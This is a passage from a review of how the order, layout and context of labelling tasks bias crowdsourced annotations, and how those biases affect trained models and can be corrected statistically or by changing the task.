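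Novikova and colleagues collected descriptions that workers wrote from either a list of facts or pictures. The descriptions written from the list scored 0.82 for similarity to the listed facts, compared with 0.62 for those written from pictures, on a scale where 1 means complete overlap in meaning. Other workers rated the picture-based descriptions as more natural (4.43 against 4.09 out of 6) and better phrased (4.40 against 4.01). The two sets were collected on different days, without randomly assigning workers, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers excluded the picture-based descriptions of 13 people who had worked on both sets.

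The lower similarity score could mean fresher wording or missing facts. The measure gives "cheap" and "low price" a similarity of only 0.36, so using one's own words lowers the score. But *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), which describes a later and larger dataset, reports that workers given pictures tended to leave out facts that are hard to draw, such as a place being a restaurant. The ratings might not reveal this, because judges rated whether a description gave enough useful information, not whether it included every fact. The later project also collected several descriptions for each set of facts, which adds variety and makes one writer's omission less damaging.

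### Conversations with chatbots

Instructions still shape what people write when developers collect preferences for training chatbots. For the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 people in five countries talked to a model and chose between its responses. The organisers guided them to talk about something related to their values, using wording from an earlier dataset called PRISM. This suits a study of where people's values differ, but it probably produces fewer everyday requests, such as help with a spreadsheet. Leaving the suggestion out for a random half of the participants would show how much it changes what people talk about and whether it also changes the kinds of response they prefer.

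## Effects of primed labels on trained models

Only some labelling errors carry over to the trained model. Earlier tweets may push some labels towards "hateful" and others away from it. In a shuffled dataset, these shifts have little to do with the wording of the tweets, so the model can't learn a rule from them, and most of them cancel out with enough examples. But a model can learn a mistake that always affects the same kind of item, such as labelling mailboxes in kitchens "bread". It can also learn to score everything slightly too low if all its training labels are too low.

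### Emotion models trained on primed ratings

Martinez-Lucas and colleagues found that annotators' ratings of English podcast clips resembled the annotators' own recent ratings, and later trained models on those clips. They first estimated how much priming should have affected each clip's ratings. For every pattern of up to three previous ratings, they calculated how far the next rating was, on average, from other people's ratings of the same clip. A clip's expected bias is the mean of these values for the patterns that preceded its ratings. In their example, the patterns preceding five annotators' ratings have values of −0.687, −0.003, 0.103, −0.145 and −0.040, so the clip's expected bias is about −0.15 points.

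Martinez-Lucas and colleagues formed two "biased" subsets, one from the 20% of clips with the lowest expected bias and one from the 20% with the highest. They also formed two "unbiased" subsets, one from the middle 20% and one from the clips with an expected bias between −0.02 and 0.02. A subset with more strongly emotional speech might be easier to learn from, so they drew about 7,000 training clips from each subset with roughly the same mix of ratings.

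A speech model was trained on each sample ten times and tested on the corpus's full test set. A score of 1 would mean the predictions matched the labels exactly. The last column gives annotators' agreement on arousal for each subset before sampling.

| Training clips | Arousal | Valence | Dominance | Agreement on arousal (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the corpus | 0.639 | 0.337 | 0.541 | 0.413 |
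| Lowest 20% of expected bias | 0.640 | 0.397 | 0.549 | 0.306 |
| Highest 20% | 0.642 | 0.339 | 0.538 | 0.351 |
| Lowest and highest together | 0.654 | 0.383 | 0.544 | Not reported |
| Middle 20% | 0.615 | 0.322 | 0.530 | 0.622 |
| Between −0.02 and 0.02 | 0.602 | 0.294 | 0.522 | 0.653 |

Models trained on the more biased clips did better than those trained on the unbiased clips, even though annotators had agreed much less about the more biased clips. But for arousal and dominance, they did hardly better than models trained on a random sample, so the main result to explain is the worse performance of the models trained on unbiased clips.

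Martinez-Lucas and colleagues expected models to be more certain about extreme emotions, which would make labels easier to learn when priming had pushed them to the extremes. When they checked, most of the models were instead more certain about neutral emotions. They also suggest, but did not test, that annotators without a clear prime may base their ratings on something irrelevant, such as volume or accent. Annotators could then agree on labels that teach a model little about emotion.

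The unbiased clips seem to be harder to predict whatever the model has learned from. For arousal, models trained on the two biased subsets together scored 0.534 on test clips from the middle 20%, while models trained on the middle 20% scored 0.500 on them. A model trained on the whole training set also scored lower for arousal on the unbiased clips (0.55 and 0.52) than on the biased ones (0.78 and 0.75). These results do not fit well with another possible explanation, that the test labels contain the same bias as the training labels, so a model that has learned the bias scores higher.

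The subsets therefore probably differ in more than priming, as the gap in agreement, from about 0.3 to over 0.6, also suggests. One likely difference is rater leniency, which the expected bias doesn't separate from priming. The biased subsets may contain more ratings from unusually generous or harsh people, who would agree less with everyone else.

The unbiased clips may also come from a different part of the project. Martinez-Lucas and colleagues report a large cluster of clips with an expected bias near zero, including some whose annotators had all just started a session. An average session had about 12 ratings, so if the order were random, five annotators would all start their sessions with the same clip only about once in 250,000 clips. A pause of more than two minutes counts as a new session in the calculation, which makes such clips less rare. But if there are many of them, annotators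 probably labelled that part of the corpus under different conditions, for example a few clips at a time.

### An earlier version with a different result

An earlier version of this study, *Analyzing the Effect of Affective Priming on Emotional Annotations* (Martinez-Lucas, Salman and colleagues, 2023), used a smaller release of the same corpus and about 5,000 training clips per subset. Models trained on the biased subsets did better for arousal, scoring 0.586 and 0.544, against 0.448 and 0.472 for the unbiased subsets. Dominance followed the same pattern. For valence, the clips closest to zero led to the best score, 0.223, against 0.196 and 0.169 for the biased subsets. *Affective Priming Score*, which links priming to labels that can limit a model's performance, cites the earlier version as showing that models do better with less biased labels, but that is true only for valence.

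The valence result reversed in the larger study, where models trained on the clips closest to zero scored worst. Neither ranking is reliable. Models that scored about 0.2 for valence had learned very little, since a model trained on the whole 2023 training set scored 0.543. In the later study, valence scores for the same subset also varied considerably between training runs.

The expected biases were also too small to do much visible harm. In the 2023 study, 81.7% of clips had an expected arousal bias of less than a quarter of a point in either direction. The two biased subsets make up 40% of the corpus, so more than half of their clips must have been below that level too. The effect of a shift this small follows from the formula for the score:

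score = 2 × r × s₁ × s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²)

Here r is the correlation between predictions and labels, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, and m₁ and m₂ are their averages. Suppose the correlation is 0.7 and both standard deviations are one point. The score is 0.70 if the averages match, and drops to 0.68 if every prediction is then lowered by a quarter of a point. In the 2025 study, arousal scores for the same subset typically varied by 0.01 to 0.03 between runs, enough to mask a 0.02 difference.

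In 2023, Martinez-Lucas and colleagues advised against removing primed clips from training data, partly because the clips sometimes seemed to help the trained models. Their results give no reason to remove the clips, but they do not show that priming helps. Testing that would require people to label the same clips with and without a prime.

### The same items with different labels

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, the researchers trained BERT language models on 2,250 of the 3,000 tweets and tested them on the other 750. They trained a separate set of models on the labels from each of the five screen layouts, repeating the training ten times, and tested each model on labels from all five. Every model learned from the same tweets, so differences between models had to come from the labels or from chance.

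The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and on tweets without it. A model that always answers "not hateful" scores 50%. Average scores for the different layouts ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. The layout that asked about offensive language first and hate speech on the next screen led to the best models for offensive language but the worst for hate speech, so no layout was best for both.

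The layout used to collect the test labels also affected performance, and by another measure it had a larger effect than the layout used to collect the training labels. For example, models trained to detect offensive language scored lower on test labels from annotators who had first judged all their tweets for hate speech. The researchers suggest that these annotators were tired by the second round, though the first round may also have changed what they found offensive.

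Different people used each layout, and each tweet had only three labels per layout, so even two groups using the same layout would have produced somewhat different labels and therefore different models. Repeating the training ten times measures the variation from the training process, but not from the choice of annotators. A second group using one of the layouts would have provided a baseline for judging differences of two or three percentage points.

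Training seemed to remove some of the differences between the sets of labels. When the researchers took the most common of the three hate-speech labels for each tweet, agreement between layouts (alpha) was 0.48 to 0.60. Agreement between the predictions of models trained on labels from different layouts was 0.75 to 0.84. One would expect this if many of the differences came from individual annotators and had no consistent connection to the wording of the tweets.

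Language models used in place of human annotators are also affected by task design. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven language models label the same 3,000 tweets using 12 versions of the task. Median agreement (kappa) between a model's labels was 0.91 when it repeated the same version and 0.76 between different versions. The share of tweets labelled hateful ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the version.

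Reiter and colleagues also compared this with the human labels. The share of tweets that received a given label had a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across the five human layouts and nearly 6 across the models' versions. The comparison is imperfect because the models' versions included changes not tested on people, such as asking for a confidence score. Another change, putting six tweets in one prompt, lowered the share of tweets labelled offensive by an average of 5.9 points. It raised the share labelled hate speech in three models and lowered it in four. The other tweets in the prompt may have influenced the labels, but the longer prompt could also be responsible, because Reiter and colleagues did not vary which tweets appeared together.

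Markiewicz and colleagues had annotators label the same dialogues before and after two weeks of other labelling, then compared how models performed with the early and late labels. They measured overlap, the number of techniques that appear in both the prediction and the label divided by the number that appear in either. When they gave a language model 30 labelled dialogues as examples, the overlap was 0.521 with early labels and 0.536 with late ones. For a smaller model trained on the dialogues, it rose only from 0.268 to 0.275.

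They interpret the improvement as a sign that the annotators had become more competent. But the test labels came from the two weeks between the early and late labels, after a session in which the organisers answered questions and cleared up technical misunderstandings. The late labels also came after that session, but the early ones came before it. So the late labels may have been better, or just closer to the test labels.

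### Search engines trained on biased labels

Eickhoff (2018), in *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, deliberately created much larger errors and tested the resulting models against independent labels. Mechanical Turk workers judged whether documents were relevant to a search topic. The documents were web pages, news articles and medical papers, and assessors from NIST, the American standards agency, had already judged them. Eickhoff compared an ordinary version of the task with four that were likely to mislead people:

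- **Anchoring:** Workers first had to judge a document from only its age, its length and a meaningless random number. They then saw the title and text and could change their answer.
- **Earlier votes:** Workers saw how many people had already chosen each answer.
- **Decoy:** Workers ranked three documents, of which one was relevant and the other two were irrelevant but similar to each other.
- **Missing details:** The page listed facts such as the document's age, but marked some of them "unknown".

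Three workers judged each of 4,500 topic-document pairs in every version. Eickhoff then trained programs to rank search results and scored them using the NIST labels. The scores in the table are for one of these programs and are higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top.

| Source of training labels | Labels matching NIST | Web pages | News | Medical papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | 79% | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
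| Anchoring | 63% | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Earlier votes | 69% | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Decoy | 71% | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Missing details | 70% | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| NIST assessors | – | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| No training | – | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The last row shows results for a standard word-matching formula that does not learn from labels. It did better than the program trained on anchored labels for all three kinds of document.

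Biased labels also changed how existing search systems ranked. Eickhoff used each set of labels to rank systems from eight past competitions and compared each ranking with the one from the NIST labels. The correlation ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 for the ordinary task but from 0.53 to 0.72 for anchoring.

Combining labels from the four misleading versions did not help much. A majority vote among the four sets would have been right about 76% of the time if their errors had been independent, but it was right only 69% of the time. Some documents may have been difficult in every version, or the different set-ups may have led workers to the same mistakes.

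These results show how much damage poor labels can do, but they don't measure the damage caused by priming. Eickhoff gave workers one document per batch to avoid sequence effects, and the anchoring version, which forced people to guess before they had read anything, is more extreme than most labelling tasks. The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of systematic and random errors. Eickhoff could have tested this by randomly changing labels from the ordinary task until their accuracy fell to 63%, then training the same program on them. If that program had done better than the one trained on anchored labels, it would have shown that the pattern of errors matters as well as their number.

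### Brain signals after emotional films

The method in *Affective Priming Score* looks for priming in the responses of people watching films, rather than in the judgements of annotators. In the main dataset, 15 people watched happy, neutral and sad film clips while researchers recorded electrical activity from their scalps. The label for each stretch of recording is the emotion that the film was meant to produce. Sadness may linger after a sad film, so that brain activity during the next, neutral film still looks sad. In that case, the label correctly describes the film but not the viewer's response.

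The method gives each short piece of a recording a score based on three distances:

score = e^(−p/0.1) / (e^(−c/0.1) + e^(−p/0.1) + e^(−o/0.1))

Here c is the distance to the average of earlier recordings with the same label, p the distance to the average for the previous film's emotion, and o the distance to the average for the remaining emotions. If c is 0.5, p is 0.4 and o is 0.7, the score is about 0.71. The researchers removed every piece that scored above 0.7, about 9% of the data.

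The researchers then counted how often a model labelled the current emotion as the previous film's. For one type of model, this happened 17.3% of the time with the original data and 8.4% with the filtered data, and accuracy rose from 77.5% to 83.7%. In a second dataset, with seven emotions, these errors also fell, but the drop was statistically significant in only one of four sessions. Accuracy on that dataset fell in four of the eight comparisons.

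A drop in these errors is weak evidence that the method detects priming. The method removes the pieces that most resemble the previous film's emotion, and a model is likely to mistake those pieces for that emotion whatever caused the resemblance. The researchers' description leaves unclear whether they also filtered the recordings used for testing. If they did, some of the improvement was almost guaranteed. A useful comparison would be to remove the same number of pieces that resemble an emotion from a film the person had not just watched. If that improved accuracy as much, the benefit would come from removing confusing data in general.

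### Why a test set can hide the error

Eickhoff could detect the damage because the test labels came from assessors who had not done the misleading tasks. A test set from the same project as the training data does not provide this check, because its labels could contain the same errors.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 pictures, and in 50 of them annotators labelled a mailbox in a kitchen "bread". Two models each get 900 of the other 950 pictures right. The first was trained on labels with the same error and calls all 50 mailboxes "bread", so it scores 95% but is right about only 90% of the pictures. The second correctly calls them mailboxes, so it scores 90% but is right about 95%. A developer who relied on the test would choose the worse model.

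A shift that affects every score is also invisible if the training and test labels share it. If annotators rate every clip a quarter of a point too low, a model can learn to do the same, and its average will match that of the test labels. In the earlier example, the model would score 0.70, and the loss of 0.02 would appear only on test labels without the shift.

When a batch is shuffled, a tweet's wording gives no information about which tweets came before it, so a model can't use the wording to predict the label shifts those tweets caused. If earlier tweets have made 50 of 1,000 test labels wrong, a model that labels every tweet correctly will score 95%, so the test makes models look worse than they are. Comparisons between models are still roughly fair, because the wrong labels do not consistently favour one of them.

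The clearest evidence that biased test labels can inflate a model's score comes from Schroeder and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 scored much higher when the people labelling the test data had seen its suggested labels. Its score for passages about health education and support rose from 0.20 to 0.76, while its score for discussion of life after the pandemic was 0.81 either way. An overall score would not show which labels had changed most. This is an extreme case, because the bias came from the model under test. Another prime shared by the annotators would raise a model's score only if the model had learned to make the same mistakes.

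*Annotation Sensitivity* found that models did no better on test labels collected with the same layout as their training labels than on test labels from other layouts. Their scores still depended on which layout was used for the test labels, so the researchers recommend using several layouts when collecting a test set.

None of these experiments changed only the items that annotators saw beforehand. Researchers could do this by collecting two sets of labels for the same training tweets, one from people who had just read abusive tweets and one from people who had just read harmless ones. They would then train a model on each set and test both models against labels from people who had seen each tweet on its own. They would also need to repeat this with new annotators, to check that the two models differed more than models trained on labels from two groups who had read the same tweets beforehand.

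## Random order and statistical correction

Organisers can limit sequence effects by giving each annotator the items in a different order, or they can collect labels as usual and adjust them afterwards. Whether either method works depends on how similar the annotators' errors are.

### When averaging removes the effect

Suppose annotators score tweets for hatefulness from 0 to 100, and each score follows this formula:

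score = value + b × (value of previous tweet − batch average) + random error

A tweet's value is the average score it would get if people saw it on its own. A positive b means assimilation, and a negative b means contrast. The formula uses the previous tweet itself, whereas the regression that Mathur and colleagues ran on existing datasets uses the label the annotator gave the previous item.

In a fixed order, every annotator has seen the same previous tweet, so the average of their scores is:

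average score = value + b × (value of previous tweet − batch average) + average random error

Adding annotators reduces only the last term. If b varies between people, its average takes the place of b in the formula, and the shift still doesn't shrink.

With a separate random order for each annotator, the same tweet follows a different tweet each time. Some of these are above the batch average and some below, so the expected shift is almost zero. (It isn't exactly zero because a tweet can't follow itself.) The shift that remains by chance has a typical size of:

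typical shift = size of b × s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the tweets' values, and n is the number of annotators.

In a made-up example, b is 0.2, s is 25 points and each annotator's random error has a standard deviation of 15 points. If all annotators see the tweets in the same order, a tweet that follows one 50 points above the average scores 10 points too high, whether 5 or 15 people label it. If each annotator gets a separate random order, the typical shift is 2.2 points with 5 annotators and 1.3 with 15. The next table includes the random error and shows the total error for a typical tweet.

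| Annotators per tweet | Fixed order | Separate random orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| 5 | 8.4 | 7.1 |
| 15 | 6.3 | 4.1 |

However many annotators the organisers hire, the error in a fixed order stays above 5 points.

Averaging scores from more workers had a similarly limited effect in the translation data that Mathur and colleagues analysed. The gap in score between translations that followed a high-scoring one and those that followed a low-scoring one was 0.18 standard deviations with one worker's scores, 0.14 with the average of five workers, 0.13 with ten and 0.12 with fifteen. Going from one worker to fifteen reduced the gap by a third, whereas it would have reduced purely random error by about three quarters. The reduction may have come from averaging out influences that workers didn't share, such as their own previous scores, and the remaining gap may include real differences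 between the translations.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides labelling errors into those due to the item, the annotator's lasting habits and the annotator's situation at the time. For example, an ambiguous sentence can mislead everyone, while a distracted annotator makes mistakes that others don't. The influence of the previous tweet is part of the situation. But if all annotators see the tweets in the same order, no analysis of the finished labels can distinguish that influence from a flaw in the item.

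### Is shuffling enough?

Mathur and colleagues consider separate random orders an easy solution, because sequence effects then become independent noise and the combined labels stay unbiased. According to the formula, the labels are indeed unbiased, but only in the sense that the errors would cancel out over many annotators. With one annotator, a random order doesn't reduce the error at all. With two, 71% of the typical shift remains, and with three, which is common for tweets, 58% remains. Separate orders would therefore have done little for the emotion dataset that Shen and colleagues describe, which had only two annotators.

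If each worker in Newell and Ruths's experiments saw the photographs in a different order, earlier pictures of food would no longer make every worker less likely to write "food" for the same photograph. That would turn the bias into noise, but a photograph labelled by only a few workers could still lack the label because of what they happened to see first.

How much the noise matters depends on how the labels are used. It largely cancels out in a translation system's average score, but not in the score of a single translation. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, make a similar point about competitions. A random running order gives every skater the same chance of going first, but the event is held only once, so any effect on the skater who goes first doesn't average out.

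### Errors that random order leaves in place

Priming shifts cancel out only if the upward and downward ones balance. Suppose a very abusive tweet makes the next one look 10 points milder, but a harmless tweet has no effect. If a fifth of the tweets are very abusive, the average score will be about 2 points too low in any random order, however many annotators there are.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues found that the share of "hateful" labels fell by 2.8 percentage points over 50 tweets. If annotators caused this drop and it was steady, giving each annotator a separate random order would spread it evenly over the tweets. Each tweet's chance of the label would then be about 1.4 points lower than at the start of a batch. Comparisons between tweets would be fairer, but the dataset would still have too few "hateful" labels, judged by that starting rate.

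Annotators can also share an error because they all know, or have learned, how common a category is. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which 57 students classified pictures of white blood cells as cancerous ("blasts") or not. Before each block of 80 pictures, the original researchers told the students what share were blasts. After two blocks that were half blasts, one group saw 12 blocks with 10% blasts and the other saw 12 with 90%.

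When 10% of the pictures showed blasts, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. Suppose each person has the same chance p of recognising a blast, independently of the others. A majority of three is then right with probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each person's chance of recognising a blast, p, is 0.6, three people deciding by majority vote recognise 65% of blasts. If p is 0.4, three people recognise only 35%, and seven recognise 29%. Voting strengthens whichever answer most people tend to give, so adding annotators lowers accuracy when more than half of them tend to be wrong.

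Reshuffling the pictures wouldn't help, because 10% would still be blasts. The students may have been reasoning well, since answering "no" to an unclear picture will usually be right if only one cell in ten is a blast. Those answers become a problem when the organisers care more about missed blasts than false alarms, or use the labels to train a model for a setting where blasts are more common.

These students had practised with feedback and then learned the exact share of blasts, which may explain why their result seems to conflict with the experiment on blue dots. People in that experiment got no feedback and had to notice for themselves when blue dots became rare, and they widened the category.

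### Alternatives to a majority vote

A majority vote gives "yes" and "no" equal weight, even if annotators are much more likely to miss a blast than to imagine one. The Dawid–Skene model, from 1979, estimates how often each annotator gives each label to items of each true kind. Suppose annotators say "blast" for 49% of blasts and 5% of other cells, and one cell in ten is a blast. If three of seven annotators say "blast", the majority says "no". But the odds that the cell is a blast are:

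(0.49 / 0.05)³ × (0.51 / 0.95)⁴ × (0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 8.7 to 1

That is a probability of about 90%. A statistical model can therefore correct an error that all annotators share, as long as the error depends on the true label in a regular way.

The calculation also assumes that annotators' mistakes are independent given the true label. Sequence effects break this assumption when all annotators see the items in the same order. If an earlier tweet leads all ten annotators to mark the next one "not hateful", the model will count their agreement as ten separate pieces of evidence.

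GLAD, another widely used model, adds the difficulty of each item:

chance of a right label = σ(annotator's ability × item's easiness)

σ converts any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. Easiness is always positive, so on a yes-or-no task, an annotator with positive ability has a better than even chance of labelling each item correctly. GLAD can represent a tweet so hard that good annotators do little better than guess, but not one that most of them get wrong because of the tweet before it.

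Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, adapted majority voting and both models to give less weight to people who label a lot. They tested this on several datasets, including the entailment labels in which Mathur and colleagues had found a negative link between neighbouring answers. The busiest workers in that dataset tended to be less accurate, and some were close to guessing. With two labels per item, the new weights raised the accuracy of majority voting from 76.9% to 80.9%. With eight labels per item, accuracy rose from 89.6% to at most 90.8%.

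In simulations, the weights made the vote less accurate when busy workers were the better ones, and organisers usually can't tell whether they are without knowing the right answers. The method also has no information about the order of items, so it can reduce a careless worker's influence on the vote but not the previous item's influence on a label.

### Adjusting probabilities with known answers

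Epping and colleagues also ran an experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Participants received feedback on a third of the pictures, which had known answers. Of the remaining pictures, which were the ones to label, 20% showed blasts. The researchers varied the share of blasts among the feedback pictures (20% or 50%) and asked participants either for a yes-or-no answer or for the probability that a cell was a blast.

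When 20% of the feedback pictures showed blasts, individual participants missed 35% to 40% of the blasts in pictures without feedback. When the share was 50%, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. This shows that feedback can change how readily people report a blast in pictures without it. When nine yes-or-no answers were combined, 28% of blasts were still missed in the 20% condition. Averaging nine probabilities reduced the misses, because an annotator who would have answered "no" could say "40%" instead.

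The researchers then adjusted the probabilities using the pictures with known answers:

ln(new odds) = α × ln(old odds) + β

The odds are p / (1 − p) for a probability p. The number α makes answers more or less extreme, and β moves them all up or down. If α and β are both 2.5, for instance, a probability of 36% becomes 74%, and 10% becomes 5%.

Adjusting each person's answers separately raised the misses to 58%. The averages of these adjusted answers were also much too low. About three quarters of the pictures with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts. One likely reason is that nine people, each with slight grounds for suspicion, together provide more evidence than any one of them alone, and a simple average doesn't reflect this. When the researchers adjusted the averages as well, misses fell to about 9%, and false alarms were about 3%.

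The method assumes that the pictures with known answers resemble the others and that the known answers are right. If experts had labelled those pictures under the same influence, the adjustment would reproduce the experts' errors. The margins of error come from repeatedly drawing nine judgements from the same participants, so they don't show how well the method would work with a new group.

The same adjustment could correct a general fall in "hateful" labels if organisers had reliable labels for some tweets. It wouldn't correct the influence of one tweet on the next, because it adjusts every 36% in the same way, regardless of which tweet came before.

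### Comments labelled together

Other methods do take neighbouring items into account. In *Leveraging In-Batch Annotation Bias for Crowdsourced Active Learning*, Zhuang and Young (2015) studied comments on LinkedIn posts. Annotators saw up to five comments on the same screen and marked the inappropriate ones, such as adverts. In one case, annotators accepted a comment with a video link when the other four comments also had links, but rejected it when it was the only one with a link.

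Zhuang and Young put comments with known labels into batches alongside different comments. Annotators were less likely to spot an inappropriate comment if the batch contained another one. They were also more likely to reject an acceptable comment if it appeared with at least two inappropriate ones. Contrast could explain the first result and assimilation the second, so a single correction for the presence of other inappropriate comments would reduce one error and worsen the other.

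Zhuang and Young write that multiple annotators can't fix this bias, which is true if everyone sees the same batch. If each annotator sees a comment alongside different ones, the errors partly cancel, as they do when each annotator gets a separate random order. But errors from a shared belief that inappropriate comments are rare would not cancel.

Their model gives every possible set of labels for a batch a weight:

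weight = exp(sum of the comments' own scores for those labels + score for the number marked inappropriate)

The probability of each set of labels is its weight divided by the total weight of all possible sets. If two comments are each equally likely to be marked or not, independently of each other, their labels will match 50% of the time. Adding 1 to the score for marking neither or both raises this to 73%. When fitted to 6,121 sets of labels for 1,000 batches of five comments, the model showed that annotators favoured marking none or all of the comments in a batch.

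Matching labels on comments from the same post may not be errors, because the comments themselves can be alike. The model accounts for this similarity only through measured features. If five comments are adverts in a way those features don't capture, the model will attribute their matching labels to the annotators.

Zhuang and Young used the model to choose which comments to send to annotators next, rather than to correct labels. They favoured batches in which the annotators' likely labels would help a classifier. Over 20 rounds, classifiers trained this way found an average of 52% of inappropriate comments when at least 95% of the comments they flagged had to be inappropriate. The average was 37.5% with the same selection method but no bias model, and 11.5% with random selection. The gain may partly come from avoiding mixed batches that confuse annotators.

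Zhuang, Parameswaran and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Crowdsourced Batches*, went on to correct the labels. They assumed that annotators sometimes judge each comment separately, and sometimes rank the comments on the screen and mark only the worst. When annotators rank, a comment's chance of being marked as the worst is its score divided by the sum of all the scores. Suppose three comments have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. An annotator would mark the second comment inappropriate 60% of the time when judging each one separately, but only 33% of the time (0.6 / 1.8) when marking only the worst.

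The method has two steps:

1. It uses batches with known labels to estimate how often annotators compare, and how many comments they mark when they do.
2. It then looks for the scores that would make the labels of all the other batches most likely, and classes a comment as inappropriate if its score is above 0.5.

On the LinkedIn data, the model estimated that annotators judged comments separately 79% of the time. When they compared comments, it estimated that they marked none in more than 60% of cases and one in about 25%. This doesn't match the earlier finding that annotators favoured "none or all", although both studies drew on the same labelling project. The estimated habit seems to depend on the model used, which is a reason not to treat either estimate as a description of what annotators do.

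The corrected labels were still better than majority voting. Correction identified 87% of the inappropriate comments, and 93% of the comments it flagged were inappropriate. Majority voting identified fewer than 80% of the inappropriate comments. Lowering the number of votes needed to flag a comment, using the same known labels, raised that figure to about 85%, so much of the benefit didn't require a model of comparison.

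The test also used an unusually large amount of data, with roughly 40 judgements for each of 651 comments. The method assumes that all annotators behave alike and that each comment appears alongside a varied set of other comments. If a comment always appears with the same four others, the labels contain little information about how annotators would have labelled it in a different batch. In simulations, majority voting got worse as annotators labelled more batches, but Zhuang and colleagues generated the simulated labels from their own model, which favours their method.

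### Scores that depend on position

Wang and Pananjady consider a judge who scores items one at a time, on a scale relative to the whole set, and can't go back. Their formula for the score is:

score = rank among the items so far / (position + 1) + random error

Rank 1 is the lowest. The first item always has rank 1 of 1, so apart from random error it scores 1/2, however good it is. The second item scores 2/3 if it is better than the first and 1/3 if it is worse. Wang and Pananjady prove that these scores minimise the squared error for a judge who knows nothing about the items to come. A judge can therefore produce a position effect without being tired, careless or primed.

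To test the idea, they asked 240 online workers to judge the sizes of five circles, shown one after another, by placing each in a tenth of the range from smallest to largest. Each of the 120 possible orders went to two workers. The two smallest circles scored lower the later they appeared, and the largest scored slightly higher. The workers seem to have kept to the middle of the scale until they had seen more of the circles.

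This can reverse a comparison. Suppose workers see the smallest circle first, then the third, fourth and fifth smallest, and finally the second smallest. By the formula, the first circle scores 1/2 and the last scores 2/6, although the last is larger. Of 50 workers who saw this order, 25 correctly remembered that the last circle was larger than the first, but 16 of those 25 had given it a lower score.

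The correction algorithm takes each item in turn, finds the rank that best fits its score, and inserts the item at that rank among the earlier ones. A score of 2/6 in fifth position implies rank 2, so the algorithm correctly places the last circle just above the first.

On the data from all 120 orders, however, the algorithm ranked the circles less accurately than the workers' raw scores did. It over-corrected because the workers had some idea of the range from the start. Wang and Pananjady allow for this by adding a number of imaginary earlier items to each item's position in the formula. A larger number represents a more experienced judge and makes the correction smaller.

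In a second experiment, workers saw five small or five large circles, then five large ones. The last five scored an average of 8.99 out of 10 after small circles and 6.78 after large ones. With 5 or 10 imaginary items, the algorithm did better than the raw scores. But Wang and Pananjady compared the settings using the circles' true sizes. They suggest that organisers could instead choose the setting that brings different judges' rankings closest together, but didn't test this.

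The correction helped with orders designed to mislead, but made the results worse when the researchers averaged over every order. A shuffled batch of tweets is more like the second case. The method also returns a ranking, whereas most labelling projects need a decision on whether each tweet is hateful. The workers had instructions to judge each circle relative to the set, so the fall from 8.99 to 6.78 partly reflects workers following those instructions.

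Random order doesn't fully solve this problem either. According to the formula, the largest of five circles should score 0.83 once the judge has seen them all, but its average over the five positions is 0.71. The smallest should score 0.17 but averages 0.29. The averages are in the right order, but the extremes are too close to the middle. In a long batch, this compression is small because most items come after the judge has learned the range.

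### Biases that survive repeated checks

The methods so far work on labels that organisers have already collected. *JABER* proposes a way to decide, after each new judgement, whether another one is worth paying for. It tracks two unknowns together: whether the current label is right, and whether a bias that people and AI models may share is affecting the checks. A preference for longer answers is one example. The chance that a reviewer supports the current label is:

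σ(w + d) if the label is right, and σ(−w + d) if it is wrong

Here w is the reviewer's ability to tell right from wrong, and d is the shift the bias causes, or 0 if the bias is absent.

Suppose w is 1 and an active bias pushes by 2 towards the current label. A wrong label with the bias gets support with probability σ(1), or 73%. So does a right label without it. Further reviews of this kind can't separate the two cases, whatever their number. If the label initially had a 60% chance of being right and the bias a 30% chance of being active, then in either case the estimate settles at:

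0.6 × 0.7 / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 78%

A method that treats the reviews as independent would end up with a probability close to 1 that the label was right. *JABER* can instead obtain a new label made from scratch, which helps if the bias affects fresh labelling differently from reviewing. It can also obtain a paid final ruling, accept the label or leave the item unresolved, depending on the costs.

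In one set of simulations where wrong labels were expensive, the method accepted a wrong label in 4.5% of cases, compared with 15.2% for a version that ignored shared bias. When wrong labels were cheaper, the method accepted them more often than that version did (26.4% against 22.1%) because further checks weren't worth the money, but its total cost was slightly lower.

These simulations assume that the strength of each bias is known and stays the same throughout the checks on an item. In real projects, organisers would have to estimate that strength, probably from items with known answers. The method also made no labelling errors in a test on FEVER, a dataset of factual claims. However, language models supplied all the judgements, so the test doesn't show how well the assumptions fit people.

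If the previous tweet caused a labelling error, a second annotator who sees the tweets in the same order could make the same mistake. A label from someone who sees the tweet after different ones would be more informative, even if that annotator is no more accurate than the first.

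## Changes to the labelling task

Statistical correction needs known answers or many labels per item, and most projects have few of either. Organisers can instead change what annotators see and do so that they make fewer errors. Researchers have proposed many such changes but have measured the effect on labels for only some of them.

### Breaks and unrelated items

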